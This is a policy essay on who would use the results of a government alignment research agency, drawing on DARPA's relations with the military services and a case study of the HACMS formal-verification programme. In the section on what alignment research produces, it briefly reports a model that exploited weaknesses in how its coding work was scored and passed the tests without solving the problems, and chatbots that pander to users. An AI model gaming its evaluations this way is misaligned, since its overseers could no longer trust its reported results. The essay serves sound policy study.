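# Who would use a government alignment research agency's results, and how those users would shape the research

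## What a transition customer is, and why alignment research has no obvious one

A transition customer is the organisation that a research agency expects to take up, pay for or deploy its results. The idea comes from a style of public research funding that began in 1958, when the US Department of Defense founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, in response to the first Soviet satellite. The United States later set up similar agencies for intelligence, energy and health, and both the United States and Britain now fund programmes of this kind on or near AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. DARPA's customers are mainly the military services, which belong to the same department. A public alignment programme has no customer as closely tied to it. Security agencies and developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models,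 could use much of its work. But both have their own aims, and an agency that tries to please a customer may end up doing research that serves the customer instead of the public.

### How an ARPA-style agency works

An ARPA-style agency gives an unusual amount of power to a small number of temporary staff. According to Windham and Van Atta's *Introduction* to a book on the agency, DARPA has about a hundred programme managers, most of them on terms of three to five years, and roughly a quarter leave each year. A manager proposes a programme, wins approval and money from the directors, then picks and supervises the universities and companies that do the work. The programme typically also lasts three to five years and has a budget of tens of millions of dollars.

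*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) compares DARPA with ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's version, and concludes that both give the funder far more control than public research funders usually have. Most public funders rank proposals by outside reviewers' scores and then leave the researchers alone. About half of the projects that ARPA-E funded between 2009 and 2015 would have missed a cut-off based on those scores. Its managers chose them anyway, and then frequently revised their milestones and budgets. A prospective customer that wanted to steer research at an ARPA-style agency would therefore have to convince one manager and that manager's superiors, rather than the panel it would have to win over at a conventional funder.

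DARPA has no laboratories, and it neither makes nor buys products for operational use. Its programmes end with a proof of concept, which another organisation has to develop into something people can rely on. A programme can therefore succeed technically and still go unused. In a fact sheet on its results, DARPA (2015) wrote that its work is "not done until those technologies are making a difference".

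Transition here means the passage of a result from the agency that funded it to an organisation that puts it to use. Two existing definitions are narrower. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, defined transition in *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) as the migration of new technologies from research to military users. DARPA's *Transition & Commercialization Strategy Development Guide* (2020), written for small businesses, generally uses the word for sales to government and "commercialization" for everything else. Neither definition suits AI research, where a company can adopt a method by reading a paper, without buying anything.

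That organisation is not always the one the agency had in mind. DARPA developed tablet software that helped ground troops in Afghanistan coordinate air support, and American firefighters later began testing and adopting the same tools. The armed forces were the customer, while the firefighters were adopters, a term that covers anyone who uses a result. A result that works but has no adopters is shelfware. Defense One reported in *DARPA needs to put more of its ideas into the hands of users* (2015) that some potentially viable DARPA technologies end up this way because they may not be mature enough for the officials who buy military equipment.

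Experts disagree about how much an agency needs a customer. GAO studied a random sample of ten DARPA programmes and found that military or commercial demand was among the most important factors in a successful transition, and that this demand was generally evident when a programme began. The sample was small, and GAO could not reliably measure transition across the 150 programmes that DARPA had completed over five years. The economist David Mowery told Congress in 2006 that having the military as a "single customer" was essential to DARPA's success. Azoulay and colleagues disagree, because the armed forces are now a small part of the market for computers and chips, and argue that a clear mission matters more.

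That would be good news for a programme without a customer, but they also want the mission to have measurable goals. Their example of a poor fit is an American initiative to revolutionise the understanding of the human brain, since nobody can quantify how well scientists understand a brain. Alignment has a similar problem, because there is no agreed measure of how well aligned a system is. When a mission has no measure, the customer's satisfaction is an obvious substitute.

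### How a customer's wants reach the research

Customer pull is the influence of an expected customer's wants on which research an agency chooses, how it specifies the work and how it judges success. Agencies invite it deliberately. *Getting the Most From New ARPAs* (2024), by a former Pentagon research director in Issues in Science and Technology, observes that a new capability has to fit the customer's existing processes, systems and perhaps even culture. DARPA learns about these because military officers take postings at the agency and the armed services co-fund projects and try out prototypes. *Tech Transition*, a course chapter for programme managers, advises them to talk to possible partners from the beginning and build those partners' constraints into the programme's design. This is sensible, because a new material that a factory can make on its existing equipment is more likely to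 be adopted than one that needs a new factory. But the same openness also lets a customer's wants influence selection, specification and evaluation, and each of these affects the research differently.

The need for a customer affects which projects an agency selects. To get a programme approved, a DARPA manager has to answer a standard set of questions that includes "Who cares?", and in the 1970s the agency's director refused to build a stealth aircraft prototype without Air Force backing, as Cheney and Van Atta recount in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*. As a hypothetical example, an alignment agency whose customer is an intelligence service might fund a project on AI agents that leak secrets and turn down one on chatbots that flatter lonely users.

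Specification shapes a project after it has been selected, through the wording of the problem and the constraints that researchers must treat as fixed. In 2010, ARPA-E required applicants for funding to develop new ways of storing electricity on the grid to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, and that figure later became the industry's benchmark. In a hypothetical alignment case, a developer will accept a monitoring tool only if it adds less than 1% to the cost of running a model, so the researchers drop every more thorough design. Outsiders will find this kind of influence the hardest to see, because the project keeps its title and staff.

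A programme's evaluation determines what counts as success. DARPA managers have to name a programme's midterm and final "exams" before it starts, and ARPA-E projects that missed major milestones were far more likely to lose their funding early. Suppose a programme on honest AI ends with a trial of how fast officers can finish a plan, and the system that stops to flag uncertainty comes last. Whoever wrote that exam would control the programme, even if a public body had chosen every topic in it.

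### What alignment research produces

A common definition of alignment is that an AI system's goals, values and behaviour match what its creators or operators intended. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which has more than a hundred contributors from companies, governments and universities, notes that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. In practice, most researchers work on the narrower problem of "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

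Even that is hard, because developers train models towards something they can measure, which only approximates what they want. A chatbot that learns from users' approval may learn to pander to their opinions. In one documented case, a model found weaknesses in how its programming work was scored and passed the tests without solving the problems. Alignment research tries to prevent and detect such failures, while capability research makes systems able to do more, whatever people use them for. The two overlap, since a method for supervising very capable models can also help a company build models that humans cannot reliably check. Casper and colleagues warn against "safetywashing", which means citing safety as a motive for work that brings no net benefit to safety.

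Alignment research has five main outputs. Training methods shape how a model behaves. Interpretability tools examine its internal workings, for example to find signs that it represents a statement as false while asserting it. Evaluations test what a model can do and what it tends to do, and they include red-teaming, in which people try to make it misbehave. Proofs and assurance tools are meant to provide something closer to a guarantee. The main example is formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. Theory supplies concepts and arguments, for instance about when a weaker AI can safely oversee a stronger one.

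None of these has any effect until somebody acts on it, and the somebody differs.

| Output | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Developers | Change how they train their models |
| Interpretability tools | Developers, and auditors with access to a model's internals | Run the tools and respond to what they find |
| Evaluations | Developers, regulators, security agencies | Make a release, a licence or a purchase depend on the result |
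| Proofs and assurance tools | Developers, security agencies, operators of power grids, data centres and other infrastructure | Install the verified component, or demand a proof from suppliers |
| Theory | Later researchers | Turn it into a method or a test |

Developers are the only users who matter for training methods. An outsider can try a method on a model with publicly downloadable weights, and Casper and colleagues place such models only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. This is useful for research, but a closed model stays the same until the company that owns it decides to retrain it. Much the same is true of interpretability. Some developers have begun to supplement their alignment tests with interpretability tools, but it is unclear how often the tools beat simpler methods.

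Nobody can yet prove much about the behaviour of a leading model. Proofs about the software around the model look more practical, such as proofs about code that an AI wrote or the barriers that contain it. A grid operator or a defence ministry can insist on those proofs without any developer's permission. A programme's choice of outputs therefore partly determines who its customer will be, even if that wasn't the intention.

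Most of the field has little contact with any of these users. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 35% were on interpretability, 19% on red-teaming and 18% on alignment training, and only 0.8% drew on deployed systems. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, the standardised tests that many evaluations rely on. They found a gap between the benchmarks' intended purpose and their usefulness for evaluating deployed systems. Five interviews cannot show how common this problem is, but it is the problem one would expect when so few papers draw on deployed systems.

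### Why the customer is unclear

When DARPA develops an aircraft, the Department of Defense funds the research, buys the product and gets the benefit. With alignment research, taxpayers would provide the funding and the public would get most of the benefit, but a few companies own the models.

Economists have a standard account of why this leads to too little research. Safety research has high up-front costs and much of its value goes to others, which makes it close to a public good, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that public grants "remain essential". Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a supply chain where one company provides a language model and several others compete to build products on it. The provider may invest too little in safety because it does not receive the full benefit of its investment. Tsoy did not measure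 real firms, but the mechanism is plausible.

The usual conclusion is that governments should fund alignment research, but a grant pays for discovering a safety method, not for using it. If the method makes a model slower, more expensive or later to market, and most of the benefit goes to other people, a developer has as little reason to use it as it had to invent it. There is some evidence for this worry. Casper and colleagues judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and they call for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers adopt good practice. Developers' own commitments are often voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the safety frameworks in which several developers have, since 2023, set out how they plan to evaluate, monitor and control their most advanced models.

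Developers and security agencies do want some of what alignment research offers. Developers have commercial reasons to care about the reliability and security of AI agents, because doubts about both are holding back sales. Security agencies need systems that follow orders even when an adversary is trying to subvert them. Both want operator control, an AI system's reliable obedience to whoever is running it, which is narrower than safety for everyone the system affects.

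Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever harm it does to others, and social alignment if it pursues the broader goals of society, taking everyone's welfare into account. In one example, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. The model does so, political polarisation rises sharply, and Mark changes nothing, although he has full control of the model. The people who are worse off were never his customers, and they would not be the customers of a research agency that worked for him. The position paper *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) goes further and argues that people can use alignment methods themselves as weapons, although it does not call for the research to stop.

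Operator control still benefits people other than the operator. A system that ignores its operator can hurt bystanders too, and rules that protect third parties are of little use if the operator cannot make the system follow them. So a customer who pays for operator control pays for part of what the public needs. It is much less clear how much more the public needs and who would ask for it. Regulators are the obvious candidates to ask for it, but they do not train the models.

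A public alignment programme can therefore fail in two opposite ways. It can be captured, meaning that customer demand becomes so strong that the programme does defence or product research under the name of alignment. Or it can keep its distance from customers and produce shelfware, meaning good results that never lead a developer to retrain a model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has no designated customer, so it has less to fear from capture and perhaps more from shelfware. Funders can shift the balance through programme design, but avoiding one failure does not guarantee avoiding the other. An agency could suffer both if it fits its research so closely to one customer's systems that nobody else can use it, and that customer then loses interest.

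## DARPA and the military services

DARPA is a good case for studying customer pull because its main customers, the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, have been the same for almost seventy years, and several reviews have examined how it deals with them. The services have their own budgets and laboratories. DARPA cannot order them to use its results, so it has to persuade them.

### How a result reaches a service

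DARPA managers normally start looking for someone in one of the services who might want the result before the research begins, and they usually include a transition plan in a new programme's first documents. *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson, Larriva and Tennyson, 2001), a DARPA-funded study by the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, found that success depended heavily on three people: the DARPA manager, the manager at the company doing the work, and the service's agent, who handles the contract. Together they have to find a use for the product, demonstrate it and look for another buyer if the first one loses interest.

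The manager and the service then try to agree on what DARPA will demonstrate and who will pay for the work afterwards. A good demonstration can matter more than the paperwork. The Marine Corps doubted that a new kind of add-on armour tile would stay attached in combat, so the developers tested a set on one vehicle during a Marine exercise. The driver accidentally went off the edge of a gully. The vehicle was badly damaged but lost no tiles, and the Marines bought the armour.

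A service that wants to adopt a new project may not have the money when the project needs it. Each service has its own multi-year spending plan, the Program Objective Memorandum, and a new project has to compete for a place in it with everything else the service wants. The services settle these plans long before they spend the money, so a prototype that works this year may have no funding next year. Richardson and colleagues found that the immediate need for money was often a bigger problem than the high total cost.

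When DARPA hands over a product, another organisation takes over the funding. About 60% of the products that the Potomac researchers traced from the 1990s went straight to the service organisations that buy equipment. Another 30% went through companies, which paid for further development themselves and then sold the product to a service. The remaining 10% went to a service laboratory for more research and had the least impact on average.

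People in defence call the gap between the end of DARPA's funding and the start of a service's the "valley of death". The programme to develop SPEAKeasy, a radio that used software to do jobs that had previously needed several separate radios, nearly ended there. The Air Force and the Army had both asked for the work, and the radio exceeded expectations in a 1996 exercise. Six months later a new DARPA director stopped the programme and took back its last thirty months of funding. The Army said it had no money for the radio in its spending plan, and the Air Force wanted a finished product. An Air Force laboratory eventually agreed to continue the work on a small budget.

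Then DARPA's programme manager mentioned the SPEAKeasy radio at a retirement ceremony to an official from the Secretary of Defense's office, who set up a working group. In late 1997 the Pentagon's acquisition chief in effect told all the services to adopt a design based largely on SPEAKeasy. The Navy, which had contributed no money, was the first to use it. The radio's survival depended on that chance conversation, even though two services had asked for it and DARPA had shown that it worked.

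The valley of death between research and adoption gives the services a lot of influence over DARPA, because a service that doubts a project can leave it out of its spending plan and wait, rather than veto it. In DARPA's *50 Years of Bridging the Gap*, the defence analyst Richard Van Atta writes that military users often respond to an unfamiliar idea by ignoring it, delaying, or pressing DARPA to keep developing it until little risk remains. Carrying on leaves DARPA with less money for new ideas, but the project may be abandoned if DARPA stops. After DARPA decided that it had done enough on uncrewed aircraft, they took more than a decade, and special attention from the Secretary of Defense's office, to come into use.

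A programme manager with only a few years in the job has good reason to avoid all this, and the easiest way is to pick a project that a service already wants and design it to fit something the service already plans to buy. The service can therefore influence the research without giving DARPA instructions.

DARPA can sometimes get its work adopted over a service's objections, because the Secretary of Defense can overrule the service. In the early 1960s DARPA argued that soldiers should have a lighter rifle with a smaller, faster bullet, but the Army's chief of staff rejected it in favour of the heavier M-14. DARPA bought 1,000 of the lighter rifles for about $500,000 and had troops test them in Vietnam. In 1963 the Secretary, Robert McNamara, stopped production of the M-14 and used the money to buy the lighter rifle, which became the M-16. An alignment agency whose users were private companies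 would rarely have anyone with that power to appeal to.

### How many results get through

Nobody has a complete count of DARPA's transitions. Richardson and colleagues searched DARPA's records and more than 25 documents, interviewed people, and found 124 unclassified products that had reached the services in about forty years. That is roughly three a year (the study's figure of 1.6 is an arithmetic error). The true number is probably higher, because many projects changed hands several times before anyone used them, companies often didn't credit DARPA, and managers left after a few years without keeping good records.

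The researchers estimated a success rate by tracing what happened to eighteen programmes that DARPA started in fiscal year 1991. Twelve of them, or 67%, had produced something that a service was using or had included in a major system under development. That rate is surprisingly high for an agency that is supposed to take big risks. The researchers had expected 18% to 25%, based on industry's experience with new products. In a 2013 review, GAO found a similar rate, over 70%, for Pentagon programmes whose whole purpose is to move technology into use.

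This is partly because 1991 was an unusual year. Nine of the eighteen programmes either aimed to put a technology into military equipment or were consortia with industry, which share costs and probably take fewer risks. Seven of those nine succeeded, compared with five of the other nine.

The successful 1991 programmes also seem to have mattered less. The researchers rated each product's impact from 1 to 3, and the 1991 group averaged 1.33, against 1.52 for the 1990s as a whole and 1.7 for DARPA's entire history. They gave only six products in forty years the top mark, which was for dramatically changing how a service operates. The six included stealth aircraft, the Internet and ATACMS, a long-range Army missile, but nothing from the 1990s. These ratings are subjective, and a product's importance can take decades to become clear. Still, one would expect this pattern if DARPA had become better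 at satisfying its customers by attempting less.

Richardson and colleagues judged that customer pull was the main motive behind about 74% of the products delivered in the 1990s. The other 26% came mainly from technology push, in which DARPA develops an idea and then looks for someone to take it. The study has no matching figures for projects that failed, so it can't show whether pull makes success more likely. Both approaches have produced important results. Stealth and the Internet came from technology push, while ATACMS answered a need that the Army already recognised.

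GAO's 2015 review could not give an overall transition rate because DARPA had defined and assessed its programmes' outcomes inconsistently. According to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015), one disputed programme was described as having gone on to "follow-on development", but GAO counted it as a failure to transition because its funding had ended.

GAO found four factors behind success in its sample of ten programmes. Working closely with the likely users and achieving clearly defined technical goals helped once a programme was under way. The two factors GAO ranked as most important were military or commercial demand and a link to a research area in which DARPA had a lasting interest. DARPA's own persistence with a subject therefore seems to help too, and a programme can have that without any customer.

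GAO's main complaint was that DARPA treated transition as secondary to radical invention, gave managers limited training in it and did not regularly assess their plans for it. It recommended regular assessments, more training and wider sharing of technical data from completed programmes. According to Nextgov, the Defense Department replied that transition was already a "key focus". GAO eventually closed all three recommendations because the department had not carried them out. An agency captured by the services would be unlikely to attract this criticism.

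### When military demand changed the research

The clearest case of military demand driving DARPA's research followed the 1991 Gulf War. Later assessments found that US forces had struggled to communicate, identify targets and share intelligence. The Pentagon's research director asked DARPA to help because the services could not solve these problems alone. Around the same time, a new requirement obliged DARPA's managers to win a service's support early, plan near the start for transferring the technology to it, and set out how the service would fund the transfer.

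According to the Defense Science Board's *Investment Strategy for DARPA* (1999), a report by outside advisers to the Pentagon, the requirement for early support from the services changed the research. Many programmes became shorter and built towards a specific military demonstration. Managers needed something to show the services early on, and they became more reluctant to take risks. The requirement thus affected which projects managers proposed as well as how they ran them.

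The board's task force could not confirm this with numbers. Between fiscal years 1996 and 1999, DARPA's spending on applied research rose from $754 million to $928 million, while its spending on advanced development, the category closest to finished equipment, fell from $1,358 million to $1,217 million. Basic research stayed at around $80 million. The short projects that critics had blamed, which gave military users existing technology to try out, took less than 5% of the budget. The task force also asked each of DARPA's office directors to rate the risk of their programmes and estimate how long each would take to become useful, but got no clear answer.

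Budget categories are a poor test of this kind of influence, though, because a project can stay in the applied research budget while its manager halves its length and drops the hardest part. The task force relied instead on briefings from current and former DARPA leaders and on its members' own experience, and concluded that the agency had too few high-risk, high-payoff programmes. This conclusion is informed opinion, but it deserves some weight because DARPA's senior managers had also judged that their portfolio favoured near-term, low-risk work.

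It is harder to know how much of the change to blame on the services, because several other factors pushed in the same direction as the rule on early support. DARPA had begun to enforce a four-year limit on managers' terms, and new managers could need a year to set up their programmes, so they had reason to plan for three years at most. The services had cut their own research budgets. The priority itself came from the Pentagon's research director, who oversaw DARPA, and from pressure in Congress.

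The task force judged DARPA's emphasis appropriate for the mid-1990s and said that many of the investments had succeeded. But it did not want DARPA to require a service's endorsement or money at the outset, because high-risk programmes are unlikely to get either. It supported DARPA management's plan to put 60% of the portfolio into high-risk projects that could have a large military benefit.

The Defense Science Board also found that commercial influence had affected DARPA's core research more than the short military projects had. Its main example was the Technology Reinvestment Project, a 1990s effort to develop technologies with both military and commercial uses. Companies can also draw an agency away from its mission, even one within a defence ministry.

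A second dispute broke out in the 2000s, when computer scientists complained that DARPA was giving up long-term university research in favour of short projects with quick military results. DARPA sent figures to the Senate Armed Services Committee, and John Markoff reported them in the New York Times in April 2005. DARPA's total spending on computer science had risen slightly, from $546 million in 2001 to $583 million in 2004, but the amount going to universities had fallen from $214 million to $123 million, or from 39% to 21% of the total.

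DARPA gave several reasons for the decline in its funding to universities. It was relying more on companies, it had more classified projects after the attacks of September 2001, Congress had ended some projects because of privacy fears, and some basic research had moved on to weapons development. Only the last of these plainly reflects demand from the services. That demand may also partly explain the growth in classified work, since military users often want a classified version, but it had nothing to do with Congress's decision. The services were probably one cause of the decline among several.

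### Work that no service asked for

DARPA's founders wanted to protect it from this kind of pressure. Its first director, Roy Johnson, complained in 1958 that the need for a formal military requirement had held back forward-looking research. DARPA is supposed to work on needs the services have not yet defined. Van Atta writes that it does not directly support any service or try to meet requirements the services have already identified.

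DARPA's best-known result is computer networking. In 1962 it set up an office for information processing under J.C.R. Licklider, who believed that computers could help people think and collaborate, at a time when most people treated them as calculating machines. The office had a broad military justification, since better computing might help commanders, but it was not set up to fill a service's order for a network. In 1969 its work led to ARPANET, which at first linked four computers and later grew into the Internet. The services, like almost everyone else, became heavy users of the Internet.

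Two former directors, Arati Prabhakar (2012–2017) and Stefanie Tompkins (2021–2025), told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in June 2025 that this independence survives. They were giving evidence to its inquiry *Financing and scaling UK science and technology* (2025). Tompkins said that a significant number of DARPA's 200 to 300 active programmes have no clear commercial future, and that often its military customers "actively do not want" the result. DARPA goes ahead anyway if it thinks it sees a need that they can't. She regards developing some technology that nobody ever uses as part of the agency's job.

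Prabhakar said that with every big thing DARPA ever did, it sometimes took enormous effort to get the Defense Department to act, because a more radical breakthrough is harder for its user to adopt. She was amused that people who want to copy DARPA often believe the department takes its inventions and buys a lot of them. She attributed some of the difficulty to incentives, since most Pentagon officials get punished when something goes wrong and get no reward for taking a risk that works.

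Both women described practical protections. DARPA has its own line in the defence budget, so the services do not pay for its research and cannot cut it off by themselves. When DARPA sends Congress its plans, it says they will change during the year. Tompkins said it also tries to avoid formal partnerships in which both sides put in money at the start, because a partner who has paid is usually reluctant to let DARPA stop. The services do still co-fund some projects. Programmes have technical milestones at which managers must decide whether to continue, and DARPA tries to bring in the next user as the results become clearer.

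Some of those users are outside the military. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft gave competitors access to their models for a recent competition on using AI to find and fix software flaws. Tompkins said that the companies did this because they wanted better defences for themselves and access to the people developing them. The work could be useful to the companies without any military service buying anything. This was an easy case, because DARPA and the companies wanted the same thing.

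Former directors have an interest in describing their agency as bold, and neither gave figures for how many programmes lacked a willing customer. But their account of military resistance fits the history of the M-16 and of the Javelin anti-tank missile, for which DARPA's contractors had to overcome resistance from an Army command that favoured a rival design. Even with such resistance, the services could still have a strong influence on DARPA's research. DARPA can start a programme that no service wants, but it usually needs a service, or a company that sells to one, before soldiers can use the result. Managers who want soldiers to use their results will consider the services' needs from the beginning, even if no rule requires it.

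### The Pentagon's 2026 priorities

The current American administration, which calls the Defense Department the War Department, wants research to reach soldiers faster. In *Science and Technology Posture*, the department's chief technology officer, Michael (2026), told a House subcommittee in May that he had cut an inherited list of fourteen critical technology areas to six. They are applied AI, biomanufacturing, logistics under attack, quantum technology and battlefield information, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and hypersonic weapons. After consulting the services and the intelligence agencies, he chose the areas he expected to affect the battlefield most in the near term. Each area has one senior official, who runs "sprints" meant to deliver something in months.

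The department also reorganised its research in January 2026, placing DARPA and five other units within the Research and Engineering office, which Michael leads (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon's S&T boss touts early benefits of re-org*, 2026). The purpose was to "push technology to the warfighter" through faster decisions, according to slides from the War Department's *DoW Critical Technology Areas* (2026). Another of the six units, the Defense Innovation Unit, brings commercial technology into the military. Its director, West (2026), told Congress that getting this technology to troops is "the only measure of transition that matters", and that his unit does "not science projects" but work on problems the military has identified.

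West was using that standard to describe his own unit, which has always had a more immediate job than DARPA. DARPA would become a very different agency if it adopted the same standard, since Licklider's office was a science project by any reasonable definition. But the changes to DARPA look much smaller than that. It already reported to the Research and Engineering office before 2026, so its place on the organisation chart has changed little. The Defense Innovation Unit and the Pentagon's central AI office moved more.

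The six areas do not seem to cover everything DARPA does either. Michael still called DARPA the department's engine of "scientific discovery and technological surprise". One of the programmes he praised is a competition to improve medical triage after mass-casualty events, which doesn't obviously belong to any of the six. The War Department has said space and microelectronics will continue to get funding, although neither is on the list.

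Stephen Winchell, DARPA's director since May 2025, has emphasised both military uses and unconventional research. He previously led work on AI and autonomous systems at another Pentagon research office and was chief engineer of Project Maven, a military AI programme. DVIDS's *DARPA director addresses U.S. Naval War College, Naval Postgraduate School alumni* quotes him committing DARPA to surprises that would "transform today's battlefields and dominate future battlefields". Zoldi's *Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?* (2026) reports that at a conference in May 2026 he invited anyone with an idea too wild for other funders to bring it to DARPA. He also told the conference that private companies now lead in much of the space industry, and ISS Tracker's *DARPA chief says agency must harness commercial space boom* (2026) reports that he wants DARPA's space work to act more as a conduit to that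 market. In space, at least, companies may come to influence DARPA's choices more than the services do.

For DARPA, the change so far is mostly in rhetoric. None of these announcements requires a manager to win a service's support before starting a programme, the rule that did much of the damage in the 1990s. There is still reason to worry, because Michael, who oversees DARPA, has said that the six areas "mandate" how the department allocates its investments, talent and leadership. In the 1990s, too, the pressure came from a Pentagon research chief with an urgent near-term priority, and DARPA's programmes became shorter and more cautious even though its budget categories showed no such shift. If that happens again, it will probably show in the length of new programmes and the timing of their first demonstrations before it shows in the budget.

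## HACMS: a safety technology with a military user

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ended in 2017, used formal verification (computer-checked proofs) to try to build drones and other vehicles that hackers could not take over. It was not about AI, but it shows what a military user can do for a safety technology and how far the benefits spread afterwards.

### What the researchers proved

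Hackers often break into systems through small mistakes in code. In 2011 researchers showed that they could take over a car with a song file. The file played normally on a computer, but extra data hidden in it overflowed the memory that the car's CD player had set aside, which let the researchers run their own code. Testing catches some mistakes like this, but a proof can rule out every mistake of a given kind.

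*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), written partly by DARPA staff, reports that two existing products gave the agency confidence that proofs could work on real vehicles. One was CompCert, a verified compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine. The other was seL4, a verified microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can reach. An Australian laboratory had developed seL4 before HACMS began.

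The team working on aircraft had US$18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*. It used a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Everyone in the programme could study the quadcopter, but only researchers with links to Boeing could work on the helicopter. The team developed its methods on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter.

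The researchers first rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, much of it in a new programming language that prevents common memory errors. They then proved that the software could not misuse memory in the way the car's CD player had, that it would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that any valid message that reached the quadcopter would eventually reach its motor controller. Without the third proof, a quadcopter that discarded every message, including valid ones, would have counted as secure.

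Designers can rarely replace all the software on an existing aircraft, so the team used seL4 to divide the computer that communicates with the ground into partitions. A program in one partition cannot read or change anything in another, except through channels the designers allowed. The camera software ran on ordinary, unverified Linux in its own partition. The team did not have to prove anything about this software, because seL4 kept any damage it could do within that partition.

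### What the proofs left out

A proof covers only what its specification mentions, and it holds only if its assumptions are true. The HACMS team assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers had no physical access to the vehicle. They could not guarantee that a radio message would get through, since an attacker can always jam the signal. The helicopter's flight computer kept an unverified commercial operating system, which the team accepted because its communication with the outside world passed through the verified computer.

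Such gaps can matter in practice. In 2011 the researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs in C compilers, including some in CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. Otherwise it did far better than the other compilers, and testing it for about six years of processor time revealed no other case in which it produced wrong code.

*A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* treats every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft. It says that limiting in advance what a legitimate user could do with a military drone would be a mistake. Of the project's assumptions, this one reveals the most about the customer. It is almost pure operator control, which suits an air force. It also made the proofs easier, because the researchers only had to define when a command was authorised, not whether it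 was a good idea. An aviation regulator might have wanted a drone that refuses to fly near an airport, even if an authorised user ordered it to.

In the last phase, the team added verified software that keeps the aircraft inside a set area. The software was meant to contain hackers and software faults, not to protect bystanders from the operator. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that HACMS also did not address apparently harmless commands that can make a drone fail.

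### How the vehicles stood up to hackers

DARPA hired professional hackers, known as the Red Team, to attack the vehicles before the work began and after each phase. It later invited anyone at DEF CON, a hacking conference, to try to hack the quadcopter.

| Test | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Six weeks, with the source code and documents | They took over the quadcopter in flight and got into the helicopter's systems within an hour |
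| Quadcopter after phase 1 | Six weeks, with the source code and design documents, but wireless attacks only | They could not break in |
| Both aircraft after phase 2 | The same, plus full control of the partition that held the camera software | They could wreck the camera software but could not leave the partition or disturb the flight |
| Helicopter flights at the end | An infected USB device and malicious camera software already on board | The aircraft kept flying safely |
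| Quadcopter at DEF CON, 2021 | An open challenge | Nobody succeeded |

These tests were demanding. The attackers knew the whole design, and their success against the original vehicles shows that they were skilled. But DARPA was paying them, and they had only six weeks, while a hostile government could spend years. The Red Team's final report claimed resistance to "most forms of attack". DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a proof of this kind "implies someone cannot hack it".

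A university project would have struggled to arrange any of this. The helicopter was a stand-in for one that American special operations forces use, and DARPA's *HACMS* describes an attack on it in flight with two test pilots on board. The pilots noticed no difference in how it handled, which helped answer the worry that verified software would be too slow. Boeing engineers, some of them from its defence business, converted the helicopter with limited help from the researchers. The methods therefore worked for people who had not invented them, which a laboratory demonstration could not have shown.

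### Who adopted the tools

In the final phase, DARPA studied how the military could use the tools on ground robots, self-driving trucks, ships' control systems, networked weapons and satellites. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would start to demand proofs in their contracts. Companies would then learn to produce them and reuse the skill in civilian products such as insulin pumps.

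This has happened slowly, if at all. By 2025, DARPA reported that many of its tools had moved to the military services, but acknowledged that until recently their complexity had kept the defence industry from adopting them widely.

The main obstacle was labour. The seL4 microkernel has about 10,000 lines of code and took two person-years to design and write. Proving it correct took another eleven person-years, plus nine for research and better tools, and the proof was about 480,000 lines long. ARIA, which cites HACMS as a precedent in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), gives a figure of about 27 person-years for the verification. Few people could do this work. A 2006 study estimated that there were fewer than 5,000 experts in these methods worldwide.

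The work also continues after the first proof, because a version for a new type of processor needs its own proofs. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by some of seL4's creators, finished the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors only in August 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which first looked at seL4 in 2016 for its own security systems, supported that work and so helped improve a product that anyone can use. Having a security agency as a customer can therefore benefit the public, at least when the agency wants the same thing as everyone else and the result is open.

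An adopter also has to build a lot on top of seL4, because a microkernel leaves out most of what an operating system normally does. *The seL4 Microkernel* (2024), a paper on military ground vehicles, warns that proofs for the missing software can be prohibitively expensive. *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles* (Qu, 2024) describes how the team at the Chinese carmaker NIO grew from two or three people in 2021 to about forty. They had to write their own memory management, file system and networking, and had trouble finding developers with the right experience. The car went into mass production in September 2024.

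Other civilian adopters include the maker of a voice system for air traffic and maritime controllers, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors*. Nobody has an independent count of users. The foundation exists partly to promote seL4, but it also notes that many products using seL4 are not public.

These companies could use seL4 without being customers of DARPA because it became open source in July 2014, while HACMS was still running. The aircraft team also released its own models, software and tools. A military customer might easily have objected to these releases. DARPA justifies its current push for verified software partly by pointing to Chinese hackers, and one of the most visible commercial users of seL4 is a Chinese company. DARPA deserves only part of the credit for the public benefit, since it did not create seL4. It added a convincing demonstration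 and some of the tools needed to build a whole vehicle around the microkernel.

### DARPA's second attempt at adoption

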